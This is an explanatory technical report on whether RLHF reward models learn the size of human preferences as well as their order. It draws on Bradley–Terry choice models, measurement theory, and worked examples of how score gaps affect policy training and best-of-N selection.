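# Measuring whether a reward model learns the size of preferences as well as their order

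## What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a function that gives each item, such as an answer to a prompt, a single number, with higher numbers for better items. Economists call this a utility function. Developers use reward models mainly to train other systems. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number for them, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever gets higher numbers. An engineer can sometimes write the rule for these numbers by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated walker whose reward combines points for survival and forward movement with a penalty for the effort of control. There is no such rule for a good summary or a tactful reply, so developers try to learn the reward from people's judgements.

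For language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces a human judge, who could never read that many answers. But it is a proxy, and Lambert warns that optimising against a proxy can go too far.

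Most of the judgements used to train a reward model come from annotators who see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. MultiPref, a public dataset that Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use in *ResponseRank*, contains 5,323 prompts and 10,461 distinct answers, with four annotations for each comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. MultiPref's annotators also marked whether each preference was clear or slight. Standard RLHF data lack this mark and contain only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer for each comparison. If someone picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, to take an example from Kaufmann and colleagues, such data don't show which preference was stronger.

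### From scores to choices: the Bradley–Terry model

To learn scores from choices, one needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the training objective built on it the default for reward modelling from pairs. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of two answers, the model sets the probability that a person chooses a over b at

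P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the gap u(a) − u(b), so the probability depends only on that gap. If a scores 2.4 and b scores 1.4, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a is preferred is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would give the same probability.

| Gap u(a) − u(b) | Chance of choosing a | Odds |
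|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

Each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Elo ratings in chess similarly turn a difference in rating into an expected result. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), an early study with video games, makes this comparison to Elo.

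The formula assumes that one number per answer is enough to explain people's choices, and that people choose less consistently the closer two answers are in value. Neither assumption holds exactly for annotators with different tastes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful because it leads to a simple training rule.

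### Training and ordinal accuracy

The function that produces the scores is usually a language model with a modified output. In a typical case, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) adds a linear layer on top of the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter language model, so that the network turns a prompt and an answer into one number. It trains the network on human choices in batches of 256, with one pass through the data, and reports that longer training gave worse results.

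Training minimises cross-entropy, which for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the model scores answer a one point above answer b, it assigns a probability of 73% to the annotator choosing a. The loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31 with natural logarithms, if the annotator chose a, and −log(0.27), or 1.31, if the annotator chose b. With a gap of three points, these losses become 0.05 and 3.05. After each batch of comparisons, the optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. This procedure is logistic regression on differences between scores.

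Cross-entropy therefore responds to the size of a gap. Suppose many people judge the same pair and 73% of them choose a. A model with a gap of 1 then has an average loss of 0.58. The average loss is 0.69 with no gap and 0.86 with a gap of 3, so in this case exaggerating the gap is worse than having none. With enough repeated judgements, training would push the gap toward 1. Large RLHF datasets rarely contain such repetition, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that annotators typically see a comparison only once. Information about how lopsided a choice was must then come from other, similar comparisons.

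Developers usually test a trained reward model on comparisons they set aside before training. They measure the share in which the model gives the preferred item the higher score, which is called ordinal accuracy (or choice accuracy or pairwise accuracy). This measure doesn't depend on the size of the difference between the scores, so a comparison that the model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as one that it gets right by 10.

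Even a perfect model falls short of 100% accuracy when the choices are noisy. In one set of simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues tuned their artificial choosers to err about 8% of the time, so even the true utility function would predict only about 92% of the choices correctly. A model's distance from 100% therefore reflects both its own mistakes and the annotators' inconsistency. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly calls for two checks besides held-out accuracy: calibration (whether forecasts of 73% come true 73% of the time) and the behaviour of the system trained on the reward model. It also cautions against reading the reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

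### Order and size

The psychologist S. S. Stevens provided the standard vocabulary for describing what one can infer from a score. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) responded to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a sensation. Stevens proposed classifying scales by which changes to their numbers leave them just as useful.

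On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. On the hardness scale for minerals, for example, a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the idea to a person who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Early twentieth-century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto concluded that utility is only an ordering. But the two sets of numbers imply different preferences once chance is involved, as when the person is offered either coffee for certain or a coin toss between tea and milk. The toss has an average utility of 2 under the first set, the same as coffee, but 46 under the second, where coffee has a utility of 0.

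Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which the order of temperatures and the sizes of the differences between them both carry information. The zero and the unit are conventions, so the ratio of two temperatures and the difference between them both depend on the scale. For example, 10 °C and 20 °C are 50 °F and 68 °F. Their ratio is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit, and their difference is 10 degrees in Celsius and 18 in Fahrenheit. The ratio of two differences is the same on both scales. The step from 10 °C to 30 °C (86 °F) is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C, whether measured as 20 and 10 degrees Celsius or as 36 and 18 degrees Fahrenheit.

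A positive affine transformation multiplies a score u by a positive number α and adds a constant β, giving v = αu + β. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example, with α = 9/5 and β = 32. The β cancels in a difference, so v(a) − v(b) = α(u(a) − u(b)), and the α cancels in a ratio of two differences. The ratios of differences therefore don't change when scores are shifted and rescaled. If scores may be shifted and rescaled freely, "a beats b by three times as much as c beats d" still has meaning, but "a beats b by 3" has none until someone fixes a unit. This report uses "cardinal" for information about the relative sizes of preferences, beyond their order.

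*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) describes an intermediate kind of scale, which preserves the order of the differences between values but not their proportions. In its example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 1, 2, 5 and 15. The larger of any two gaps is still the larger, but the second gap grows from twice the first to three times the first. A reward model could likewise place strong preferences above slight ones while getting the proportions wrong.

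Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula sets the unit of a reward model's scores. One point is the gap at which people choose the better answer 73% of the time. Adding a constant to every score changes no probability, and Suppes and Zinnes state as a theorem that this is the only change to the scores the formula allows when it is written in terms of differences. Doubling every score, for example, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the forecast from 73% to 88%.

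That unit depends on how steady the choosers are as well as on how much they care. Hurried annotators choose more erratically and so produce smaller gaps from the same underlying values. For a comparison of preference strengths it makes sense to let the unit go. Practice in reinforcement learning often does so anyway: in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* the researchers treated the scale as arbitrary and reset the scores at regular intervals to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. (How much of a score the data can pin down at all is the problem of identifiability.)

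### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Tests of a reward model often compare two columns of numbers, mostly using three coefficients that range from −1 to 1. The example below shows three models' scores for four items whose true scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| | Scores of the four items | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: right order, last gap too large | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
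| Model B: last two items swapped | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Model C: true scores doubled, plus 5 | 7, 9, 11, 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely a plot of one column against the other follows a straight line. It is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. For model A, the true scores deviate from their mean by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the model's scores deviate from theirs by −3, −2, −1 and 6. The products of these deviations add up to 14. The squared deviations add up to 5 for the true scores and 50 for the model's, so the correlation is 14 / √(5 × 50), or about 0.89. A positive affine transformation of either column does not change the correlation, which is why model C gets a 1.

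Spearman's coefficient replaces every number with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Model A's 10 becomes a 4, which removes the exaggeration, and the coefficient is 1. Stevens cautioned that this procedure treats the steps between successive ranks as equal.

Kendall's coefficient is the share of item pairs that both columns put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four items make six pairs, and model B gets five right and one wrong, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Its ordinal accuracy over the same pairs, judged by the true order, is 5/6, or 83%. Without ties, Kendall's coefficient is always twice the accuracy minus 1, so it is ordinal accuracy on a different scale.

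The two rank coefficients are the same for models A and C. Pearson's coefficient differs between them, but its penalty for A is small given that A's last gap is seven times too large. Model B, which gets the order wrong, has an even lower Pearson value, so a value below 1 is not enough on its own to identify the kind of error. The Pearson Distance Correlation of Kaufmann and colleagues is based on applying Pearson's formula to the gaps between items instead of their scores.

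All of this assumes that the true scores are known. In a simulation, the researcher sets them before the experiment begins. For real answers and real annotators, nobody has them. Researchers have only the annotators' choices, sometimes with hints of how strong a preference was, such as how long an annotator took or how many annotators agreed. If a reward model orders answers well, how can researchers tell whether the gaps between its scores are also right, and what should they compare those gaps against?

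## How a model can rank correctly and misjudge sizes

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write ordinal accuracy on one prompt as the probability that a randomly drawn pair of answers, y and y′, satisfies

sign(û(y) − û(y′)) = sign(u(y) − u(y′)),

where u gives the true scores, û gives the model's scores, and the sign is 1, 0 or −1. Now put every score of the model through a strictly increasing function f, one whose output always rises when its input rises, such as doubling, cubing or taking the exponential. If û(y) was larger than û(y′), then f(û(y)) is larger than f(û(y′)), and two equal scores remain equal. No sign changes, so the accuracy doesn't change either, whatever the test set.

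The function may even differ from prompt to prompt, because each test comparison pairs two answers to the same prompt. If a developer cubed the scores of all answers to medical questions and divided the scores of all poems by a thousand, the reward model would still get the same comparisons right, so its accuracy would not reveal the change. Cross-entropy on the held-out comparisons would be different.

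### Five models and a gamble

Five models score four items, a to d, whose true utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 10. These letters don't refer to the models in the table of correlations. The last two columns show what each set of scores implies about a choice between c for certain and a coin toss that yields either a or d.

| | a | b | c | d | Accuracy over the six pairs | Value of c | Average value of the toss |
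|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | | 2 | 5 |
| Model A | 5 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 100% | 9 | 15 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Model C | 0 | −1 | −2 | −10 | 0% | −2 | −5 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 83% | 2 | 5.5 |
| Model E | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 100% | 9 | 5 |

Models A, B and E all order the items correctly. Model A's scores are the true utilities doubled, plus 5, so every gap keeps its relative size. Model B shrinks the gap between c and d from 8 to 1. Model E has one large gap, as the true utilities do, but puts it at the bottom of the list instead of the top. Model D swaps a and b, so it gets one of the six pairs wrong. Model C multiplies the true utilities by −1 and gets every pair wrong, but its gaps keep their exact relative sizes, so the Pearson Distance Correlation, which compares absolute gaps, would give it the top value of 1.

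The toss has an average true utility of 5 and c has a true utility of 2, so the toss is the better choice. A decision-maker who uses the scores from A or D takes the toss. One who uses the scores from B or E keeps c and gives up 3 units of true utility on average. The model with 83% accuracy therefore leads to a better decision here than two models with 100% accuracy.

Model D's success depends on the odds, though. Let p be the chance that the gamble yields d. The gamble is exactly as good as c when

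p = (u(c) − u(a)) / (u(d) − u(a)),

which is 2/10, or 20%, for the true utilities. This threshold is a ratio of two differences, so model A has the same one. For B it is 67%, for E 90% and for D 11%. If the chance of d is 15%, the gamble is worth only 1.5 and c is the better choice, but by D's scores the gamble is worth 2.35, and someone who trusts them will choose wrongly. The scores of B and E mislead over much wider ranges, from 20% up to 67% and from 20% up to 90%.

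*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves a general result that explains A's performance. In reinforcement learning, a trajectory is one complete run through a task, and its return is the total reward collected during that run. If the expected returns under one reward function are a positive linear transformation of those under another, both functions favour the same option in any choice between two distributions over trajectories. Model B is an increasing but not linear transformation of the true reward, so the two can favour different options even when the only uncertainty is a single coin toss.

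To explain why preference strength matters, Kaufmann and colleagues describe an AI system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. RLHF involves gambles even when nothing in the task looks risky, because a language model samples its answers at random. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) formally treats a language model as a lottery over possible answers to each prompt. The standard objective ranks these lotteries by their average score. If one language model always answers c and another is equally likely to answer a or d, choosing between them is the same problem as the coin toss, and an optimiser using model B's scores would favour the first.

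### Trade-offs between prompts

When one language model is trained for many prompts, improving its response to one prompt can worsen its response to another. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two language models and three prompts. The first model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, a gain of 100 units. The second has slightly better style on the other two, a gain of 0.2 units each. The second model therefore wins on two of the three prompts, but the first has the larger total gain, 100 units against 0.4.

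A reward model can rank the answers correctly on all three prompts and still get this choice wrong. If it puts the medical gap at 0.1 and each stylistic gap at 0.2, it scores the better answer higher every time, but the two stylistic gains together outweigh the medical one. The size of the medical gap also determines how many stylistic gains would outweigh it. If the medical gap is 100 and each stylistic gap is still 0.2, it takes 501. A developer who finds that trade unacceptable needs a larger medical gap, and reordering the answers can't express this.

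Whitfill and Slocum also work out exactly how much freedom the scores have. They assume that the developer's preferences between language models obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, under which the contributions of the separate prompts add up. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ then represent the same preferences between language models if and only if

r₁(x, y) = α · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for every prompt x and answer y, with α greater than zero. The constant b(x) may vary from prompt to prompt. Every language model has to answer every prompt, so each of them receives the same b(x) and the comparison between them stays the same. But there is only one α, so all prompts must share a unit. Accuracy is unaffected by a much larger class of changes, including a separate increasing function for each prompt.

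To see whether such trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the losses on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher than at the start, so training improved the fit to some comparisons and worsened it for others. A higher loss on a pair of stored answers doesn't prove that the language model's own answer to that prompt got worse. The same paper contains an impossibility theorem about learning such trade-offs from wins and losses alone.

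### Training with a penalty

Researchers call the system they train a policy: a rule that, for a given prompt, assigns a probability to each possible answer. If RLHF did nothing but maximise the average score, the ideal policy would give the top-scoring answer every time, and for a single prompt the order would settle everything. But developers also want the policy to stay close to the language model they started from, partly to preserve what it learned before. They therefore maximise

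average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the starting policy and r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers that the new policy generates. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away from the start.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

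π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for r(y), which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

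Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π\*(y)/π\*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

Training multiplies the policy's starting odds between two answers by an exponential function of the gap between their scores. An increasing transformation of the scores does not affect ranking accuracy, but it can change these gaps and therefore the trained policy.

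Suppose the four items from before are four answers to one prompt, the starting policy gives each of them 25%, and β is 2. With the true utilities as rewards, the four exponentials are exp(0) = 1, exp(0.5) = 1.65, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(5) = 148.4. They add up to 153.8, so the share of d is 148.4/153.8, or 96.5%. The same calculation for three of the models gives the other rows.

| Scores used as reward | a | b | c | d | Average true utility |
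|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3.25 |
| True utilities | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 96.5% | 9.70 |
| Model B | 10.2% | 16.7% | 27.6% | 45.5% | 5.27 |
| Model D | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 96.5% | 9.69 |
| Model E | 0.3% | 18.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% | 5.85 |

Model D's mistake hardly matters, because it concerns two answers that the trained policy almost never gives. Models B and E rank the answers correctly, but they understate the advantage of d over c, and their policies give d only about half the time.

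The table omits model A because its result depends on whether β is rescaled. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, since the constant also appears in Z and cancels. It also shows that multiplying all rewards by a number has no effect if β is multiplied by the same number. Model A therefore yields the same policy as the true utilities if β is raised from 2 to 4. If β stays at 2, the policy produces d 99.95% of the time.

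Setting β to 0.25 nearly corrects model B's error on this one prompt, since its policy then gives d 98% of the time. But β usually applies to all prompts at once. Suppose a second prompt has four answers that really are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and model B gives them those scores. Model B now scores the two prompts identically, so its policies for them are identical at every β. With the true utilities and β = 2, the best answer gets 96.5% on the first prompt and 45.5% on the second, where the gains are too small to justify moving far from the starting policy. No single value of β can produce both results from model B's scores.

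These calculations give the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. The gaps between scores also affect how fast a policy improves. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the starting policy tends to produce.

It is less obvious which gaps to train on. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider one answer that people prefer to a reference answer 99% of the time and another that they prefer 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these answers score 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference. With β = 1, the 2.3-point gap multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10. They argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the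 two answers, and a learned reward model probably couldn't tell them apart reliably.

They propose using the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference as the reward. The ranking stays the same, but the factor drops from 10 to 1.01. The proposal follows from the goal of making it likely that an answer is good enough, meaning better than the reference. Someone who wants the best possible answers could reasonably prefer other gaps. So even when scores predict people's choices perfectly, the gaps between them may be the wrong size for a given purpose, and a test of sizes needs a target beyond the ranking.

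The same issue comes up when developers add the scores of several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In another example from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties. A second beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Their summed Bradley–Terry scores are equal, at about 4.4 points above the reference, because the second answer's high score on one property makes up for its low score on the other. With the transformed rewards, the first answer comes out ahead by a factor of 1.8. The transformation doesn't change how either reward model ranks the answers, so separate accuracy tests of the two models could not distinguish the original scores from the transformed ones.

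### Where the order is enough

Reward models also have uses that don't depend on the sizes of the gaps between their scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change which answer scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model achieves a higher average true reward with this method than a perfectly accurate one. In the running example, models A, B and E would pick the same answer from any set of candidates.

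The proof requires perfect accuracy, which learned models don't have. For an imperfect model, accuracy alone doesn't determine how much it loses by picking wrongly. Suppose the language model draws two answers at random, and each of the four has a 25% chance on each draw. Model D picks wrongly only if the two are a and b. This happens one time in eight and loses 1 unit, for an average loss of 0.125 units. A model that instead swapped c and d would also have an accuracy of 83%, but it would lose 8 units one time in eight, or 1 unit on average. In both cases, the loss depends on the true gap between the swapped answers, not on the size of the model's own gaps.

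Kaufmann and colleagues point out that in deterministic tasks, where an action always has the same result, the optimal policy depends only on the order of the outcomes' returns. This applies to the returns of complete outcomes. If a reward model instead scores individual steps and the system adds up the scores, the sizes of those scores affect which total is highest.

Developers often judge a trained language model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which its answer beats one from the starting policy. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the aim is the highest win rate with the usual penalty for leaving the starting policy, the reward to use is the probability that an answer beats a random answer from the starting policy, with ties counting half. With the four items at 25% each, the scores of A, B and E all give the same rewards, which are 12.5% for a, 37.5%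 for b, 62.5% for c and 87.5% for d.

The optimal policy still follows the exponential formula, so gaps still determine the odds. But the gaps now come from the ranking and from how often the starting policy gives each answer. The step from c to d is as large as the one from a to b, although the true differences are 8 and 1, respectively. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the win rate is the goal. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the language model that leaves the medical error in place has the higher win rate.

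## Theory: what choices can reveal about the size of a preference

For much of the twentieth century, most economists held that choices can show only the order of a person's preferences. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) calls this position ordinalism and splits it into three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only put options in order, and choices only inform an observer about that order. The economist R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that nobody could express claims about the intensity of preferences in terms of acts of choice, and that only introspection or questioning could support such claims.

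The philosopher Patrick Suppes rejected the last two claims. He and several co-authors looked for kinds of choice, including gambles, that do carry information about the size of a preference. Suppose a person prefers a coin toss between w and z to a coin toss between y and x. By expected utility, u(w) + u(z) > u(y) + u(x), which rearranges to u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). We can therefore tell from the choice which difference in utility is larger. This was difficult to test in the laboratory because subjects cared whether a coin landed heads or a die showed an odd number. The experimenters eventually engraved a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ, but their data were still inconclusive.

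In preference data for language models, people don't choose between such gambles. But they sometimes choose differently when given the same two options, and they do so more often when the options are close in value.

### Utilities from repeated choices

Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives the gap as the logarithm of the odds:

u(a) − u(b) = log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability of choosing a over b. If people choose a over b 73% of the time and b over c 88% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 2. The gap between a and c must then be 3, even if nobody ever compared them. Setting c to 0 puts b at 2 and a at 3, and the only remaining freedom is to add a constant to all three scores.

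This works for any set of items linked by chains of comparisons. If people only compared a with b and c with d, one could add 100 to the scores of a and b without changing any predicted choice. With a finite number of choices, a stricter condition applies to the graph that has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each choice. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the classical result that the best-fitting scores are unique up to an added constant if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any item to any other by following arrows. An item that has won all its comparisons breaks this condition because no arrow leads to it, and the fit keeps improving as its score rises.

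The calculation also depends on using the logistic curve. A common alternative is the cumulative normal curve. For choices of 73% and 88%, the curve makes little difference. The second gap is 2.0 times the first with the logistic curve and 1.9 times with the normal one. For 73% and 99.9%, the ratios are 6.9 and 5.0. Data could in principle decide between the curves, since they predict different choices between a and c (in the 73% and 88% case, 95.2% for the logistic curve and 96.3% for the normal one), but telling these apart would take well over a thousand judgements of that one pair.

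Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, avoid committing to a curve. Writing P(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b, they ask when there is a utility function such that

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The main requirement is the quadruple condition: if P(a, b) is at least P(c, d), then P(a, c) must be at least P(b, d). It follows from rearranging u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) into u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), where u is utility. Someone violates the condition, and no utility function fits their choices, if they choose a over b 80% of the time and c over d 70%, but a over c only 55% and b over d 60%.

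Davidson and Marschak also report a theorem from the economist Gérard Debreu's paper *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). The theorem adds two conditions to the quadruple condition. First, the set of items must have no gaps. For example, if people choose b over a 80% of the time and c over a 60% of the time, then for every percentage in between there must be an item that they choose over a exactly that often. Second, P(a, c) must depend continuously on P(a, b) and P(b, c). If all three conditions hold, a utility function exists and is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

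With enough items, the relative sizes of preferences follow from the order of the choice probabilities alone. Assuming a logistic curve adds a unit and gives much sharper predictions when there are few items. Suppose people choose a over b 70% of the time and b over c 80% of the time. Davidson and Marschak's definition of a utility function then requires only that they choose a over c at least 80% of the time, while Bradley–Terry, which uses the logistic curve, requires about 90%.

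Calling these differences preference strengths also assumes that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish utility functions that are unique up to a positive affine transformation from those that are unique in this sense only within a chosen format. Bradley–Terry utilities are of the second kind, because they are unique in this sense only when the model is written in terms of utility differences. Three items with utilities 0, 1 and 2 could instead have the values 1, 2.7 and 7.4 (the exponentials of the utilities), with the chance of choosing an item from a pair equal to its value divided by the pair's total. Both versions predict the same choices, but the two steps between items are equal on the first scale, while the upper step is 2.7 times the lower one on the second. Preferring the first scale therefore depends on the assumption about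 consistency, and Baccelli and Mongin find it unclear whether Suppes himself interpreted choice probabilities this way.

### One choice per pair

RLHF datasets rarely contain enough judgements of the same pair to compute these frequencies. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a reward model can still learn about sizes, partly because cross-entropy loss is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

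The other part is the network's tendency to give similar scores to similar answers, which lets single choices about many similar pairs stand in for repeated choices about one pair. For example, annotators might judge 1,000 pairs once each, where one answer in each pair contains one more factual error than the other. If they choose the more accurate answer in 730 pairs, a network that scores answers by counting errors has to give every pair the same score gap, and the loss is lowest when that gap is about 1.

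The reward gaps a network learns depend on which pairs it treats as similar. Suppose half of the pairs differ by a trivial error and half by a serious one, and annotators choose the better answer 60% of the time in the first half and 95% in the second. The correct gaps are 0.4 and 2.9. A network that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error fits the overall rate of 77.5% and gives every pair a gap of 1.2.

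A network that treats every pair as unique has the opposite problem. Widening the gap in favour of the annotator's choice always lowers the loss, so the gap grows without limit if nothing ties the pair to other pairs. Developers can stop this with regularisation, such as a penalty on large values. With a penalty of λ/2 times the squared gap, the gap settles at about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and about 3.4 for λ = 0.01. But for a given λ, it settles at the same value for every isolated pair, whether the annotator's preference was slight or overwhelming.

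Kaufmann and colleagues also argue from experience that if standard training produced arbitrary gaps, RLHF would probably struggle to produce good policies. This is weak evidence that the gaps are accurate, because in the earlier example, training on Model B's scores still improved the policy even though they badly understated the largest gap.

### Near-certain choices

Choice frequencies are least informative about the strongest preferences. Raising the probability of choosing an answer from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the gap, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.7. Between 99% and 99.9%, the gap grows from 4.6 to 6.9. If 100 people judge a pair, they all choose the preferred answer 37% of the time when the true probability is 99% and 90% of the time when it is 99.9%, so a unanimous result is consistent with either gap.

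Estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 judgements. A gap of 4.6 takes about 10,000 and a gap of 6.9 about 100,000. Intermediate answers reduce the number needed. If two other answers divide the gap of 6.9 into three steps of 2.3, each step corresponds to a choice probability of 91%, and about 11,000 judgements in total give the same precision. This method relies more heavily on the model, because the estimate is now a sum of three gaps, which may not equal the gap between the original two answers. Response times may also help, as Kaufmann and colleagues cite research that found them most informative when preferences were strong.

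### Offsets and units across prompts

In standard data, each comparison pairs two answers to the same prompt, so the loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code. Such a dataset provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. A trained network still scores both, but the difference between their scores depends on how the network happens to generalise.

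This offset, the constant b(x) in Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness result, can vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the choice between language models. It does matter if a developer compares raw scores across prompts, for example to discard every training answer below a certain score. It also matters if a test includes score gaps between answers to different prompts.

Gaps within different prompts are easier to compare, because the choice probabilities give them a common unit. For both poems and code, a gap of 1 means that annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. But this unit reflects importance only if annotators are equally consistent in both areas. Suppose a typical flaw matters equally in both, but annotators find code harder to read and choose the better program only 62% of the time. The gap for code is then 0.5 instead of 1. Correcting it would take a separate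 multiplier for code, but Whitfill and Slocum's result allows only one multiplier for all prompts. A reward model with the uncorrected gaps therefore represents different preferences between language models than one with the corrected gaps.

### Ranking the differences

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, use rankings instead of choice frequencies. They assume that a person can rank items and can also rank the differences between items, without putting a number on any difference. If the two rankings meet certain conditions, a utility function reproduces both and is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so the order of the differences also determines their ratios.

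The earlier example from Suppes and Zinnes is consistent with this. The values 1, 2, 4 and 8 have gaps in the same order as 1, 2, 5 and 15 but in different proportions, which is possible because four items are too few to determine the proportions. The third item lies 43% of the way from the lowest item to the highest with the first set of values, and 29% of the way with the second. Three more items are enough to tell the sets apart. The first is halfway between the lowest and highest items, so its gaps to both are equal. The second is halfway between the lowest item and the first new one, at 25%, and the last is halfway between those two new items, at 37.5%. The third original item ranks above this last one if the first set of values is right and below it if the second is, so a person's ranking can rule out one of the sets. Ten rounds of halving would locate an item to within a thousandth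 of the range.

Suppes and Winet state eleven axioms. In plain words, they require the following:

- The person can compare any two items and any two differences, and neither ranking runs in circles.
- The difference between x and y is the same as the difference between y and x, and swapping an item for an equally good one changes nothing.
- Differences add up. If y lies between x and z, the difference between x and y is smaller than the one between x and z, and joining two smaller differences never gives more than joining two larger ones.
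- Any two items have a midpoint. If one difference is larger than another, some item inside the larger one still marks off at least the smaller one.
- No difference is infinitely larger than another, so enough small steps always cover a large one.

No finite set of answers can have all these midpoints. Suppes and Winet's example is an experiment with six household appliances. A housewife receives a toaster and a waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, she prefers the waffle iron to the toaster by at least as much as she prefers the blender to the waxer. Suppes and Winet concede that six appliances can't satisfy the axioms, and expect a larger number to come closer to satisfying them. The method also assumes that the appliances are independent, so that owning one doesn't change what another is worth.

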